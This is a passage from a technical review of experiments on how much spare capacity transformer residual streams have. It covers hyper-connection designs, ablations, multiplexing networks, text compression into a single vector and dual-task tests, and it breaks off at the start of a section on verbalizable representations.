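Tolerance for rounding is also weak evidence of how many directions a model uses, because a model could work well with 8-bit activations and still need its whole width. In the smooth spectrum that matched Llama's effective rank, the weakest direction has 28% of the average variance. The noise from 8-bit rounding has less than 0.01% of the average variance, so every direction remains easy to read. The noise would match the variance of the weakest direction only at about two bits.

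### Removable directions and free ones

Removal experiments can overstate how much of the stream a model needs, because later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training. Moriello and colleagues measured part of this effect by removing 35% of the width of Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity was 57 when they chose all the directions from the intact model, but 27 when they chose each layer's directions after slicing the layers before it. In Llama-3.2-1B with 30% of the width removed, adjusting one set of attention weights to suit the narrower input lowered perplexity from 23.3 to 20.4. The same amount was removed with and without the adjustment, so some of the damage came from a mismatch between the weights and the narrower input.

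The experiments can also understate what the model uses. They detect only what matters on the test text, so a direction used only for tax law would look useless if the test text were recipes. Later layers can also repair damage. In the work on the prediction-based decomposition, a single rotation at an early layer turned the leading part by more than 100°. By the second-to-last layer, it was back within 2° of its original direction in all seven models that had neither separate expert blocks nor GPT-OSS's design. The models had evidently kept enough information elsewhere to rebuild it.

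A direction that a model can lose without harm may not be available for a second computation. Deleting it raises the loss by about ½λ*h*, which is nearly zero if the variance λ is tiny, but writing a signal of strength *a* into it raises the loss by about ½*a*²*h*, which can be large. Training on ordinary text does little to make the layers insensitive to a direction that is always close to zero. The roughly equal sensitivity across GPT-2's dimensions suggests that a signal written into a low-variance direction would disrupt the model no less than the same signal written into a high-variance one.

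Further training could teach the layers to ignore a second signal, just as fine-tuning helps a sliced model recover. Training could also teach a model to work with less width from the start. Ashkboos and colleagues note that, at 13 billion parameters or fewer, small models trained normally outperform larger ones sliced to the same size.

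## Training experiments that widen or narrow the residual stream

Deleting directions from a trained model shows whether that model needs them, while training a new model with a wider stream shows whether width limits performance. If width is a limit, increasing it should lower the loss even when the amount of computation barely changes, but it should have no effect if the stream already has plenty of unused room.

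Widening the residual stream of an ordinary transformer also adds parameters, which could themselves lower the loss. Doubling the width doubles the size of every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, even if the number of heads and neurons stays the same. Hyper-connections avoid this problem by giving the model several parallel streams while each block still computes at the original width. Models with more streams reach a slightly but consistently lower loss. However, extra streams also let later blocks read selectively from earlier outputs, so a shortage of room in the stream is only one possible reason for the gain.

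### How hyper-connections work

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single vector for each token with *n* vectors, each of width *d*. The model then works as follows:

1. It copies the token's embedding into all *n* streams.
2. Before each block, it adds up the streams, using one read weight for each, to get a single input of width *d*.
3. The block processes this input as usual.
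4. The model mixes the streams, so that each new stream is a weighted sum of the old ones.
5. It adds the block's output to every stream, multiplied by that stream's write weight.
6. After the last layer, it adds the streams together and applies the unembedding.

With *R*ᵢ for the streams, *a*ᵢ for the read weights, *b*ᵢ for the write weights and *M* for the mixing matrix, one block does this:

$$x = \sum_i a_i R_i, \qquad y = F(\text{norm}(x)), \qquad R_i \leftarrow \sum_j M_{ij} R_j + b_i\, y$$

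In the static version, the model learns these weights during training and uses the same ones for every token. In the dynamic version, it computes them from the current contents of the streams. Both versions add very little arithmetic. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, found that one four-stream design increased training arithmetic by less than 1% but training time by 7% to 27%, because the hardware has to move much more data.

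All the streams start as identical copies. If every block wrote equally to all of them and the model never mixed them, they would stay identical, and the model would behave like an ordinary transformer that stores redundant copies of its residual stream. Extra streams therefore help only if their contents diverge and later blocks read them in different proportions.

Suppose 400 active features of equal strength interfere with the one that a block needs, and the width is 4,096. By the earlier formula, the readout noise in a single stream is 0.31. If the model spreads the 400 features evenly over four streams, the noise falls to 0.16 for a block that reads only the stream containing its feature. It stays at 0.31 for a block that adds all four streams together.

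Zhu and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens each, using dynamic weights.

| Design | Validation loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stream | 2.811 | 62.5% |
| Hyper-connections, 1 stream | 2.819 | 62.3% |
| 2 streams | 2.802 | 63.0% |
| 4 streams | 2.781 | 63.8% |
| 8 streams | 2.778 | 62.8% |

The one-stream version serves as a control because it can adjust the strength of every connection but has no extra storage. It did slightly worse than the ordinary design, so adjustable connections alone don't explain the gain. Four streams gave most of the benefit, and doubling to eight lowered the loss by only another 0.003.

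Mixing can make training unstable because the mixing matrices multiply together from block to block. If each of 86 matrices lengthened a signal by 5%, the signal would end up 66 times as long. The manifold-constrained version, mHC, prevents this by making every entry of the mixing matrix non-negative and then rescaling the rows and columns until each adds up to one, as *xHC* (2026) explains. Every new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and multiplying any number of these matrices together cannot amplify the streams.

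The constraint also removes most of the benefit of mixing. In 15-billion-parameter models, Zhang and colleagues got a loss of 1.678 with an ordinary stream and 1.660 with four streams that had learned reads and writes but no mixing. Adding constrained mixing lowered the loss only to 1.659, and unconstrained mixing lowered it to 1.657, so nearly all of the gain in these models came from the learned reads and writes.

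### The Qwen ablation

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (August 2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, separates the contributions of streams and weights in more detail. The team trained four versions of a mixture-of-experts model, which has many MLP blocks in each layer but runs only a few of them on each token. Each version had 25 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, and was trained on 560 billion tokens. The last three versions had four streams. The average covers nine tests, including MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and MATH (competition problems).

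| Design | Loss | Average accuracy | MMLU-Pro | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stream | 1.617 | 50.91% | 38.40% | 53.92% |
| mHC, static weights | 1.596 | 52.49% | 43.69% | 55.08% |
| mHC, dynamic weights | 1.594 | 54.47% | 45.84% | 59.54% |
| Gated Residual | 1.590 | 54.66% | 46.02% | 61.18% |

The team adopted a design called Gated Residual. It normalises each stream separately, multiplies every coordinate by a token-dependent gate between 0 and 1, and averages the streams to form the block's input. Writes still use one weight per stream, and the streams never mix. The team found that finer control over reads lowered the loss, while finer control over writes barely reduced it.

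The loss fell by 0.027 in total, a 2.7% reduction in perplexity. Four streams with static weights account for 0.021 of this, or 78%. They account for a much smaller share of the gain in average accuracy, 1.58 of 3.75 percentage points, or 42%. Making the weights depend on the token hardly changed the loss but added almost two points of accuracy.

The Qwen team also tried a simpler design to measure the effect of width alone. Each block read a weighted sum of the streams and wrote its output to one of them, taking the streams in turn. The design added only a few parameters per block. On a model of the same size, trained on 400 billion tokens, it lowered the loss by roughly 0.01.

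The team attributes this reduction to widening alone, but the design also lets later blocks select among the outputs of earlier ones. With four streams, each stream holds the outputs of every fourth block, so a later block that weights the streams unequally also weights some earlier blocks more than others.

To find out what the streams contain, the team compared a 20-layer Gated Residual model with an otherwise identical single-stream model. The streams never mix, so each is a plain sum of earlier outputs, and the team could calculate how much each earlier block contributed to each later block's input. One stream carried contributions between distant layers, while the other three mostly carried them between nearby layers. The long-distance stream received most of its content at the first layer, and later blocks added little.

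This stream mainly preserved the output of the first layer's token-mixing block, which uses a recurrent substitute for attention. That output made up 2.0% of the input to a full attention block 15 layers later in the single-stream model, and 13.8% with Gated Residual. Each of five checkpoints had exactly one such stream, with a typical span of 10.9 layers, compared with 3.4 to 3.9 for the other streams.

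It is unclear whether this counts as a need for more room. In a single stream, what later blocks add interferes with early outputs, and keeping those outputs separate avoids this. But the model mainly did this for a few early outputs. Only 21 of the 780 possible paths between blocks both spanned at least one layer and increased their share of the later block's input by at least five percentage points.

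The team then tested whether each block needs all four streams by restricting it to the two with the highest gates. Loss and accuracy hardly changed in pre-training, but the model was clearly worse after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Pre-training results can therefore understate how much a model relies on the extra streams.

### More streams and wider access

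*xHC* compared four and 16 streams using mHC on a model of 2.5 billion parameters. Going from four streams to 16 lowered the loss by only 0.006 and increased the training computation by 32%. Storage is therefore probably not the main constraint, because if it were, 16 streams should have been much better than four.

One explanation is that each block produces only one output vector, which the streams can receive in different amounts, so additional streams become increasingly redundant. The paper's design, also called xHC, varies what the streams receive. After each MLP block, it computes three extra vectors by combining the output with the outputs at up to 11 preceding tokens, and each stream receives its own combination of the four vectors. To save computation, each block updates only four of the 16 streams, although it can read all of them.

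A separate set of models with 10 billion parameters shows how much each change contributed.

| Design | Streams | Validation loss | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stream | 1 | 2.029 | none |
| mHC | 4 | 2.004 | 0.6% |
| mHC | 16 | 1.998 | 18.8% |
| mHC with the extra vectors | 16 | 1.984 | 20.1% |
| Full xHC | 16 | 1.983 | 3.3% |

Increasing the number of streams from one to four lowered the loss by 0.025, and going from four to 16 lowered it by another 0.006. Adding the extra vectors then lowered it by 0.014. These vectors bring in information from neighbouring tokens, which could help with any number of streams, so this last gain can't be attributed to the added storage alone. But the vectors helped more with 16 streams than with four, which suggests that the model can use additional storage when there is different information to put in it.

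In larger models with 18 billion parameters, the loss was 1.799 with an ordinary stream, 1.776 with mHC and 1.758 with xHC. Average accuracy was 40.6%, 44.8% and 48.8%, respectively.

In the usual multi-stream design, each block first combines all the streams into one vector. In *GHC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead divided each block's heads or neurons into eight groups, keeping the total number the same. Each group reads its own mixture of the streams, and each stream adds up the groups' outputs in its own proportions. They trained models with 430 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, and the model with an ordinary residual stream reached a loss of 2.0713.

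| Design | Four streams | Eight streams | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One read and one write per block | 2.0351 | 2.0323 | 0.0028 |
| Eight reads and eight writes per block | 2.0161 | 1.9966 | 0.0195 |

Doubling the streams helped seven times as much when blocks had wider access to them. Part of the difference arises because the grouped design also allows negative weights, which let a group subtract one stream from another. At four streams, allowing negative weights lowered the loss by 0.003 with one group and by 0.011 with eight.

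The result agrees with the theory of superposition, in which capacity depends more on what layers can read than on what a vector can store. Li and colleagues' models gained a good deal from more storage once their blocks could use it, so the small gain from a fifth, sixth or sixteenth stream is weaker evidence that the model already has all the storage it needs.

The two studies also give similar estimates of how much training computation four streams save. In *xHC*, the ordinary model needed 1.50 times as much computation as xHC to reach the same loss, and mHC, which has four streams, needed 1.19 times as much. Dividing 1.50 by 1.19 suggests that the ordinary model needs about 26% more computation than mHC. Li and colleagues' estimates, 1.35 and 1.10, imply 23%.

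### How trained models use their streams

A model with four times the storage in its residual stream does not necessarily use four times as much. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams of width 4,096. For each attention and MLP block, they computed one participation ratio from the read weights and another from the write weights. The ratio is four when a block uses all the streams equally, and it averaged 2.0 for reads and 1.8 for writes.

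The favoured streams changed with depth. Two of the four had the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 blocks in the first half of the network, and the other two at 36 of the 42 blocks in the second half. The streams also differed in content. After the first layer, the average cosine similarity between them was about 0.4, whereas identical streams would have a similarity of 1.

Zhao and colleagues then removed the weaker connections at every block, without retraining, and scaled up the remaining weights to keep the total weight the same. In separate tests, they replaced the mixing matrices with the identity, so the streams did not mix.

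| Change | Perplexity | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | 84.2% |
| Keep the three strongest reads | 11.42 | 83.8% |
| Keep the three strongest writes | 11.46 | 84.2% |
| Keep the two strongest reads | 12.51 | 81.3% |
| Keep the two strongest writes | 12.72 | 77.6% |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 84.3% |
| No mixing in any layer | 15.88 | 80.9% |

A block can lose its weakest connection with little harm, but two streams may not be enough even when the effective count is two. Keeping only two writes raised perplexity by 14% and reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 95.8% to 58.2%. The weakest stream also differs from block to block, so every stream is needed somewhere in the network.

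The last row doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that models trained without mixing do almost as well as models trained with it. DeepSeek's model had learned to rely on mixing in its early layers. It needed particular fixed mixtures there, since perplexity rose by only 0.2% when Zhao and colleagues replaced each early mixing matrix with its average over many tokens. A model trained without those mixtures can apparently learn to compensate.

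Small models may use their streams much less evenly. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026), one of four streams supplied most of what the blocks read and received most of what they wrote. From the fifth layer onward, that stream also contained most of the interpretable features recovered with a sparse dictionary. The streams hardly mixed after the early layers.

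Some streams may go unused because of a problem with training rather than a lack of information to store. The streams start as identical copies, so a small early advantage for one of them can grow as blocks write more to it and then read more from it. Alimaskina and colleagues multiplied each stream's starting coordinates by learned scales, which made the streams slightly different from the start. The imbalance shrank, and perplexity on web text fell by 0.9% to 7.4% in four comparisons. An unused stream is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use more capacity.

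Parallel residual streams can hold some of the same information. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters. They set two streams to zero at one layer, then restored one and measured how much of the change in the model's predictions this reversed. For one pair, restoring either stream reversed most of the change (81% and 75%), so the two were largely interchangeable. For another pair, one stream reversed 82% and the other 67%. They found no pair in which both streams were necessary.

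The added storage in these models evidently provides less effective capacity than its nominal size. In the same tests, however, DeepSeek's model needed more than two connections per block, which counts against the view that a multi-stream model is just a single-stream model with unused space.

### An image model with more to carry

Varying how much a task requires the stream to carry, while keeping the architecture the same, gives a better test of room. Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, did this with image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images, and during training it receives an image mixed with random noise. It can learn to predict either the clean image *x* or the velocity *v*, which is the clean image minus the noise. If the noisy input *x*ₜ contains the clean image in proportion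 *t*, the two predictions are related by

$$v = \frac{x - x_t}{1 - t}$$

A network that predicts the clean image can discard the noise, because the formula brings the noisy input back in afterwards. A network that predicts the velocity directly has to carry the noise through every layer to the output, while the same layers must also determine what the image shows. Liang and colleagues use "residual-stream burden" for this requirement to preserve input information for the output, and "residual-stream bandwidth" for the total width of the streams that persist from layer to layer.

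They estimated the burden from the variance spectrum of what the network must predict. The model processes images in patches of 768 numbers. Eight principal directions capture 90% of the variance of clean patches, but capturing the same share for the velocity takes 668. They therefore predicted that extra streams would help velocity prediction most, and tested this with four-stream mHC, leaving the rest of the architecture almost unchanged. The scores are Fréchet inception distances, which compare generated images with real ones, and lower is better.

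| Form of the images | Prediction | One stream | Four streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Clean image | 10.19 | 9.78 |
| Pixels | Velocity | 139.83 | 25.36 |
| Features from another model | Clean image | 5.50 | 3.93 |
| Features from another model | Velocity | 16.56 | 3.98 |

On pixels, using four residual streams barely changed clean-image prediction, but velocity prediction failed completely without them. Both networks had the same streams and the same possible routes between layers, so the difference must come from what they had to predict. This is stronger evidence than any of the language-model ablations that the residual stream's capacity can limit performance.

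However, a direct connection from the input to the output can solve the same problem. When Liang and colleagues added one, controlled by a single learned number, velocity prediction with one stream reached a score of 9.99, much better than the score with four streams. This fits their account, because the stream no longer has to carry the noise, but it also means that a model helped by extra streams may only have needed a way to carry one thing past the intervening layers.

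The score also depends on how the model divides the storage. When each of the four streams received and predicted its own quarter of the patch, the score improved from 25.36 to 13.25 with no additional width. With 16 streams and further changes, it reached 8.07.

A language model does not have to reproduce random noise at its output, so the amount of information its residual stream must carry is probably closer to that in clean prediction. The comparison is loose, because a language model's stream also has to hold information that later tokens will need. Still, it makes the modest gains from extra streams in language models less surprising. It also suggests that the room needed depends on the task. A second computation that had to keep many independent values until the last layer would need more additional room than one that needed a few values briefly.

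### Narrowing what attention reads

The opposite experiment is to train a model from the start with limits on what it can carry, and see whether it learns as well. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) did this for attention, in order to train models on computers connected by ordinary internet lines. Each computer handles part of a long text and has to send the others its keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to find and copy information. Confining these vectors to small subspaces cut the data sent by more than 95%, and models of up to about a billion parameters learned as well as they did without the restriction.

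They argue that a subspace fixed in advance could exclude the best solution, so their method first trains the model normally for fewer than 500 steps. It then uses the strongest directions of the attention weights to define the subspace, and lets the model rotate that subspace slightly for each part of the text.

The idea came from measurements of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in which the stable rank was about 0.1% of its maximum for the keys and about 0.5% for the values. Stable rank is a poor measure of how many dimensions they need, because a single strong direction can dominate it. The successful training runs are much better evidence that the keys and values need few dimensions.

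The residual stream kept its full width in these runs, so the result concerns how much attention reads from the stream, and the stream may need to hold far more than that. Each attention block could read a small subspace while other blocks used the rest. Similarly, attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B have a lower effective rank than the stream they are added to. A direct test of whether the stream needs its full width would confine the whole stream to a small subspace and leave the number of heads and neurons unchanged. If the loss stayed the same, the excluded directions would be unnecessary for the main task.

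### How much of the gain comes from room

The main rival explanation for the gains from extra streams is that they provide new routes between layers. In an ordinary transformer, a block at layer 20 receives the sum of all earlier outputs and cannot receive layer 3's output separately. With several streams, it can partly isolate that output by giving more weight to a stream that layer 3 wrote to and the blocks in between wrote little to.

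Attention Residuals is a different design that provides such routes directly. Each block uses attention to select from the outputs of all earlier blocks, or from sums of small groups of them, instead of reading a stream. Both the Qwen team and Li and colleagues compared it with hyper-connections.

| Design | Qwen team, 28 layers | Li and colleagues, 430 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stream | 1.789 | 2.0713 |
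| Four streams | 1.762 | 2.0351 |
| Eight streams | not tested | 2.0323 |
| Attention over sums of four earlier outputs | 1.773 | 2.0363 |
| Attention over every earlier output | 1.762 | 2.0322 |

Attention over every earlier output matched four streams in one study and eight in the other. In the Qwen comparison, the four-stream model had gates that the attention model lacked. When the team added similar gates to the attention model, its loss fell to 1.758, slightly lower than the four-stream model's. The same gates lowered the ordinary model's loss by only 0.002, so gates alone explain little of the gain.

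These results show that selective access to earlier outputs is enough to produce the whole gain, but they do not rule out extra room as a cause, because Attention Residuals also stores those outputs separately instead of in a single vector. By the last of the 28 layers, the model has stored more than 50 vectors, over 12 times as many as a four-stream model holds.

Even so, the extra storage gave almost no improvement over four streams. As long as each block reads only one vector of the original width, storing more than the first few vectors does not seem to matter much.

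The size of the gain also suggests that four streams are a poor substitute for one stream four times as wide. *xHC* estimates that no amount of computation could bring the loss on its training data below 0.72. The ordinary 18-billion-parameter model's loss was about 1.08 above that floor, and mHC removed 0.023 of this, or 2%. In theory, the part of the loss that depends on width is inversely proportional to it, so four streams would cut that part by three-quarters if they counted fully as width. A cut that large would match the observed gain only if that part were very small. More likely, the gain is small because the blocks still read, compute and write at the original width.

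The Qwen ablation puts an upper limit on how much of the gain can be explained by extra room in the residual stream. Four streams with static weights produced 78% of the reduction in loss and 42% of the improvement in accuracy. The simpler design, with one write per block, reduced loss by about 0.01, or 37% of the full 0.027, although it trained on fewer tokens. All three percentages also include the effect of new routes, because even static weights differ from block to block.

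No experiment gives a lower bound above zero on the benefit of extra storage alone for language models, because every stream added in these designs also gives blocks another path to choose. A cleaner comparison would divide an ordinary stream into four equal slices and give each slice its own read and write weights. This model would have similar paths but no additional storage, so the difference between its loss and that of a model with four full-width streams would be a better estimate of the benefit of the extra storage.

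## Experiments that give a model several tasks at once

If the residual stream has spare room, a model should be able to do a second task in the same forward pass with little loss on the first. Networks trained specifically for this can handle dozens of simple inputs at once. Ordinary language models can keep several ideas or possible answers active together, but they often perform poorly when they have to do two multi-step computations at once.

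A model can do poorly on two tasks at once even if the residual stream has room for both. The stream's capacity is the limit only if the tasks interfere with each other inside the vector. Steps that depend on one another need successive layers, so a long computation can need more layers than the model has. Each attention head has only one set of weights over the earlier tokens, so two tasks that look up different tokens may need different heads. A forward pass also produces only one probability distribution over the next token, so two answers have to share it even if the model computes both correctly.

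### Networks trained to share a vector

Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues (2022), in *DataMUX*, trained transformers to process several texts as if they were one. Han, Seo and colleagues (2023), who adapted the method to images in *ConcatPlexer*, describe the mixing step as an average. With *x*ᵢ for the vector from text *i* at one position, the transformer receives

$$h = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i(x_i)$$

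where each φᵢ is a different fixed random matrix, usually a rotation. After the last layer, a separate small network for each text extracts its answer from the shared vector.

Without the rotations, you couldn't tell from the average which word came from which text. Random rotations put the texts' features in nearly perpendicular directions. According to the earlier interference formula, 19 other texts in a stream of width 768 add noise of about 0.16 times a feature's strength if that feature makes up its text's entire vector. If each vector is instead a sum of ten equally strong features, the noise is about half the strength of each feature. Tasks that need only a few features per input should therefore be easier to combine.

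*MIMONets*, by Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023), uses a similar method. It combines each input with its own random key, adds the results, processes the sum, and separates the outputs with matching keys. For images, it also adds a training penalty that encourages the network's layers to preserve the angles between vectors, so inputs that start nearly perpendicular stay nearly perpendicular.

The table gives the change in accuracy from processing one input at a time.

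| Network | Task | Inputs mixed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataMUX transformer | Whether one sentence follows from another | 20 | Less than 2 lower |
| DataMUX transformer | Whether one sentence follows from another | 40 | Less than 4 lower |
| MIMONets image network | Small images, 10 or 100 classes | 2 | 0.1 to 0.7 higher |
| MIMONets image network | Small images, 10 or 100 classes | 4 | 1.2 to 3.2 lower |
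| MIMONets transformer | Long sequences | 2 | 1.1 lower |
| MIMONets transformer | Long sequences | 4 | 3.4 lower |
| Han and colleagues' direct adaptation of DataMUX | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 2 | 24 lower |
| Han and colleagues' direct adaptation of DataMUX | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 4 | 30 lower |

Losses can also stay small with more images. *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) reports 93.1% accuracy with eight image tasks mixed together and 97.0% with two.

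The ImageNet result shows how much the task matters. Telling a thousand kinds of object apart probably takes more intermediate features than choosing between three options, and those features have to share the vector too. The amount of information in the answers can't explain the result, because two ImageNet labels contain only 20 bits, while 40 answers to a question with three options contain at most 63. Han and colleagues gave each image its own, shorter series of positions for most of the processing. Accuracy with two images rose from 54% to between 62% and 70%, although they also changed how the network divides images into tokens.

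Some of the difficulty comes from attention. Menet and colleagues explain that ordinary attention produces a single score for each pair of tokens, so mixed inputs get one blended score instead of one each. They used a different form of attention that keeps the scores approximately separate, and recovered the individual inputs in every layer. On synthetic sequence tasks, their network reached at least 96.5% accuracy, while an earlier method reached at most 20.0%. The earlier method's failure therefore doesn't show that the vectors were too small to hold all the inputs.

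These experiments show what a model can do when trained to process several inputs at once, but they don't measure how much unused capacity an ordinary model has. *RevMUX* (2024) notes that such methods typically train the base model together with the parts that mix and separate the inputs. The extra capacity can also help with a single task. When Menet and colleagues put the same image into every channel and averaged the answers, the network was slower but more accurate. Training on one task might therefore fill most of the available capacity with redundant copies.

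### How much text one vector can hold

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, directly measured how much text a single vector can store. They froze a language model and, for each text, optimised one vector placed before the text until the model could predict the text from it. They then looked for the longest texts for which the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens.

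| Model | Longest book passage (tokens) | Longest sequence of random words (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

Random words provide a stricter test because the model can't guess them from context. Book passages can be longer because the model already predicts part of the text, so the vector only has to supply the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector reduced the total uncertainty about the text by nearly the same amount for books (about 4,900 bits) and random words (about 4,500 bits). Fan fiction published after the models' release gave almost the same results as books, so the models were not simply recalling passages from training.

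An ordinary input vector represents one token, which takes 17 bits to specify in Llama's vocabulary. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each could specify a theoretical maximum of about 3,860 tokens. On books, adding one of Kuratov and colleagues' best vectors let Llama-3.1-8B correctly predict about 1,094 more tokens than it could without the vector, or 28% of that maximum. On random words, the gain was 623 tokens, or 16%.

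Width explains only part of the differences between models. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B are both 2,048 wide, but Llama recovered about three times as much text. Pythia-2.8B is wider than Pythia-1.4B but recovered fewer tokens (128 versus 160). How much a vector can usefully store therefore depends heavily on how well the trained layers can read it, as the theory of superposition also suggests.

The experiment provides much less evidence about concurrent reasoning. The model recovers the text one token at a time, over as many as 1,568 forward passes, and each pass has to extract only the next token. The vector also holds only the stored text, since no other task needs that position. The vectors come from a long search that an ordinary forward pass cannot perform. Kuratov and colleagues note that earlier systems, which compress text with a trained encoder, typically achieve a lossless compression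 ratio of no more than ten to one.

### Several answers to one prompt

Models can compute more than one answer in a forward pass without special training. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave models prompts that mixed examples of three or four tasks, with 20 examples of each in random order. In one prompt, the tasks were naming a country's capital, naming its continent and writing its name in uppercase. The prompt ended with a new country and no indication of which task to do.

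They tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on four such mixtures, using 100 prompts for each. In every case, the model gave substantial probability to the correct answers for at least two of the tasks. The split was often uneven. Llama gave more probability to sums written in digits than to sums written in words, and all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter of a word when the other option was the first letter.

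Xiong and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model on prompts that each contained only one task, such as copying the second of eight characters. When they then gave it prompts with an equal mix of examples from two tasks, the model gave each task's answer a probability of about one-half. The ability to combine tasks therefore doesn't require training on combinations.

The final layer produces all the probabilities at once, so the model must have computed at least the beginning of each answer in the same pass. This is good evidence that the stream can carry several results at the same time. But the tasks in a mixture share a query and often much of the computation. For example, giving the sum of 91 and 83 in digits, English, French and Spanish requires only one addition and four ways of writing the result.

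The split in probability is also a poor measure of interference, because the answers have to share a total probability of one. With four tasks, an answer at 25% may be computed just as well as an answer at 100% in a single-task prompt. Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer transformer can perform *K* tasks at once if it has *K* heads in each attention layer.

### Two chains of steps in one pass

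Tasks with several dependent steps are a harder test. In an earlier experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to answer algorithmic problems with a single number, so it could not write out intermediate steps. They compared how many steps it could do when given one problem and when given two independent problems whose results it had to add.

In one problem, the model had to repeatedly apply a table that maps each number from 1 to 30 to another number. With one table, it had some success at up to six applications. With two tables, it could apply each once almost perfectly, but it never learned to apply both twice, even when the tables had only six entries. In another problem, it managed five alternating additions and multiplications in one expression. With two expressions, it managed three operations in one and one in the other, but did poorly at three and two. Across two problems, the model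 could do about as many total steps as in one, or fewer.

A model that can do six steps in a row has enough layers for this task, because two independent chains of three steps can run side by side in the same layers, with one more step to add the results. Limited depth alone would therefore not produce this result. The cause could be a shortage of room in the stream, but it could also be a shortage of attention heads. Each use of a table requires a head that finds the right entry in the prompt. Running two chains side by side would take two such heads at each stage, and a model with only one would have to delay the second chain.

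The model may also have failed to learn a method it could have carried out. The researchers used only 900 to 1,700 examples for each problem and trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which does not reveal how it changes the model. The DataMUX results show that, with much heavier training, a transformer can learn to process separate inputs in parallel, although on tasks that need fewer dependent steps. The GPT-3.5 test is therefore better evidence about what that model could readily do than about the limits imposed by its width.

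### Counting and reading with a second task

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) looked for interference in newer models by asking them to count identical items. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more than half the time. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each received a second task before the items, and capacity was measured five times in each condition. The second tasks included applying a rule to a row or grid of digits and following a chain of pointers from one entry to the next. Two controls of similar length, a grid with its answer already printed and a reading question, tested whether the longer prompt alone caused problems.

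| Second task | Model | Counting capacity relative to counting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Both | 0.90 to 1.03 |
| Pointer chain | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.67 |
| Rule applied to a grid | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.89 |
| Rule applied to a grid | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.81 |
| Rule applied to a row | Both | 1.08 and 0.92 |

The pointer chain result is the clearest, because capacity fell in all five measurements. Gemini's 0.81 is not statistically distinguishable from its matched control's 0.91. The row rule appeared to reduce capacity by 36% and 28% in single measurements, but both effects disappeared in the repeats, which shows why repetition matters. With the grid rule, Claude kept most of its counting capacity but answered only 65% of the grid questions correctly, so counting accuracy alone can miss poor performance on the other task.

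Dai and Fan conclude that the evidence is limited to one second task per model and does not distinguish a shared resource from other kinds of interference. Their other results suggest that a shortage of storage is unlikely to be the main limit on counting. Even a count of 627 takes only ten bits to store, and changing the character between the items reduced one model's capacity from 89 to 19, although the count takes no more room. Lack of depth doesn't explain the limit either, because letting models reason in writing, which gives them many more serial steps, left the median capacity unchanged in 77 comparisons.

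Dai and Fan also found that a linear readout from the early layers of six open-weight models recovered the exact count 69% to 96% of the time when the count was within the models' counting capacity. Beyond that capacity, the early readout still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the readout from the last layer fell. The stream evidently still held some information about the count that the later layers did not turn into a correct answer.

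Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, mixed simple additions into sentences, with one symbol between each pair of words. They asked seven models a question about each sentence, and in some trials also asked for the sums. Some sentences were implausible, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender. A model that processes such sentences shallowly will tend to swap the roles and answer as if the bartender blends the cocktail.

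In a control condition, the models could ignore the sums, which separates the effect of extra work from that of cluttered text. Solving the sums reduced accuracy on implausible sentences beyond the effect of the clutter in GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, though o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100%. The other four models generally did no worse when they had to solve the sums than when they could ignore them. The division between these two groups is not entirely firm, because solving the sums increased the gap between plausible and implausible sentences in all seven models when the correct answer was "yes".

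Emura and Sugawara excluded trials with wrong sums, so their comparison doesn't include arithmetic failures. The comparison is also only indirect evidence about the residual stream, because the models could answer the sums and the question over many forward passes and attend back to the sentence each time.

### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, studies several contents of one forward pass more directly. It describes the J-space, a small part of the stream's contents consisting of concepts that the model could put into words, whether or not it is about to do so.

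To find these concepts, the researchers measured how a small change to the stream at one layer affects the final layer. For each layer ℓ, they averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, and over the same and all later positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

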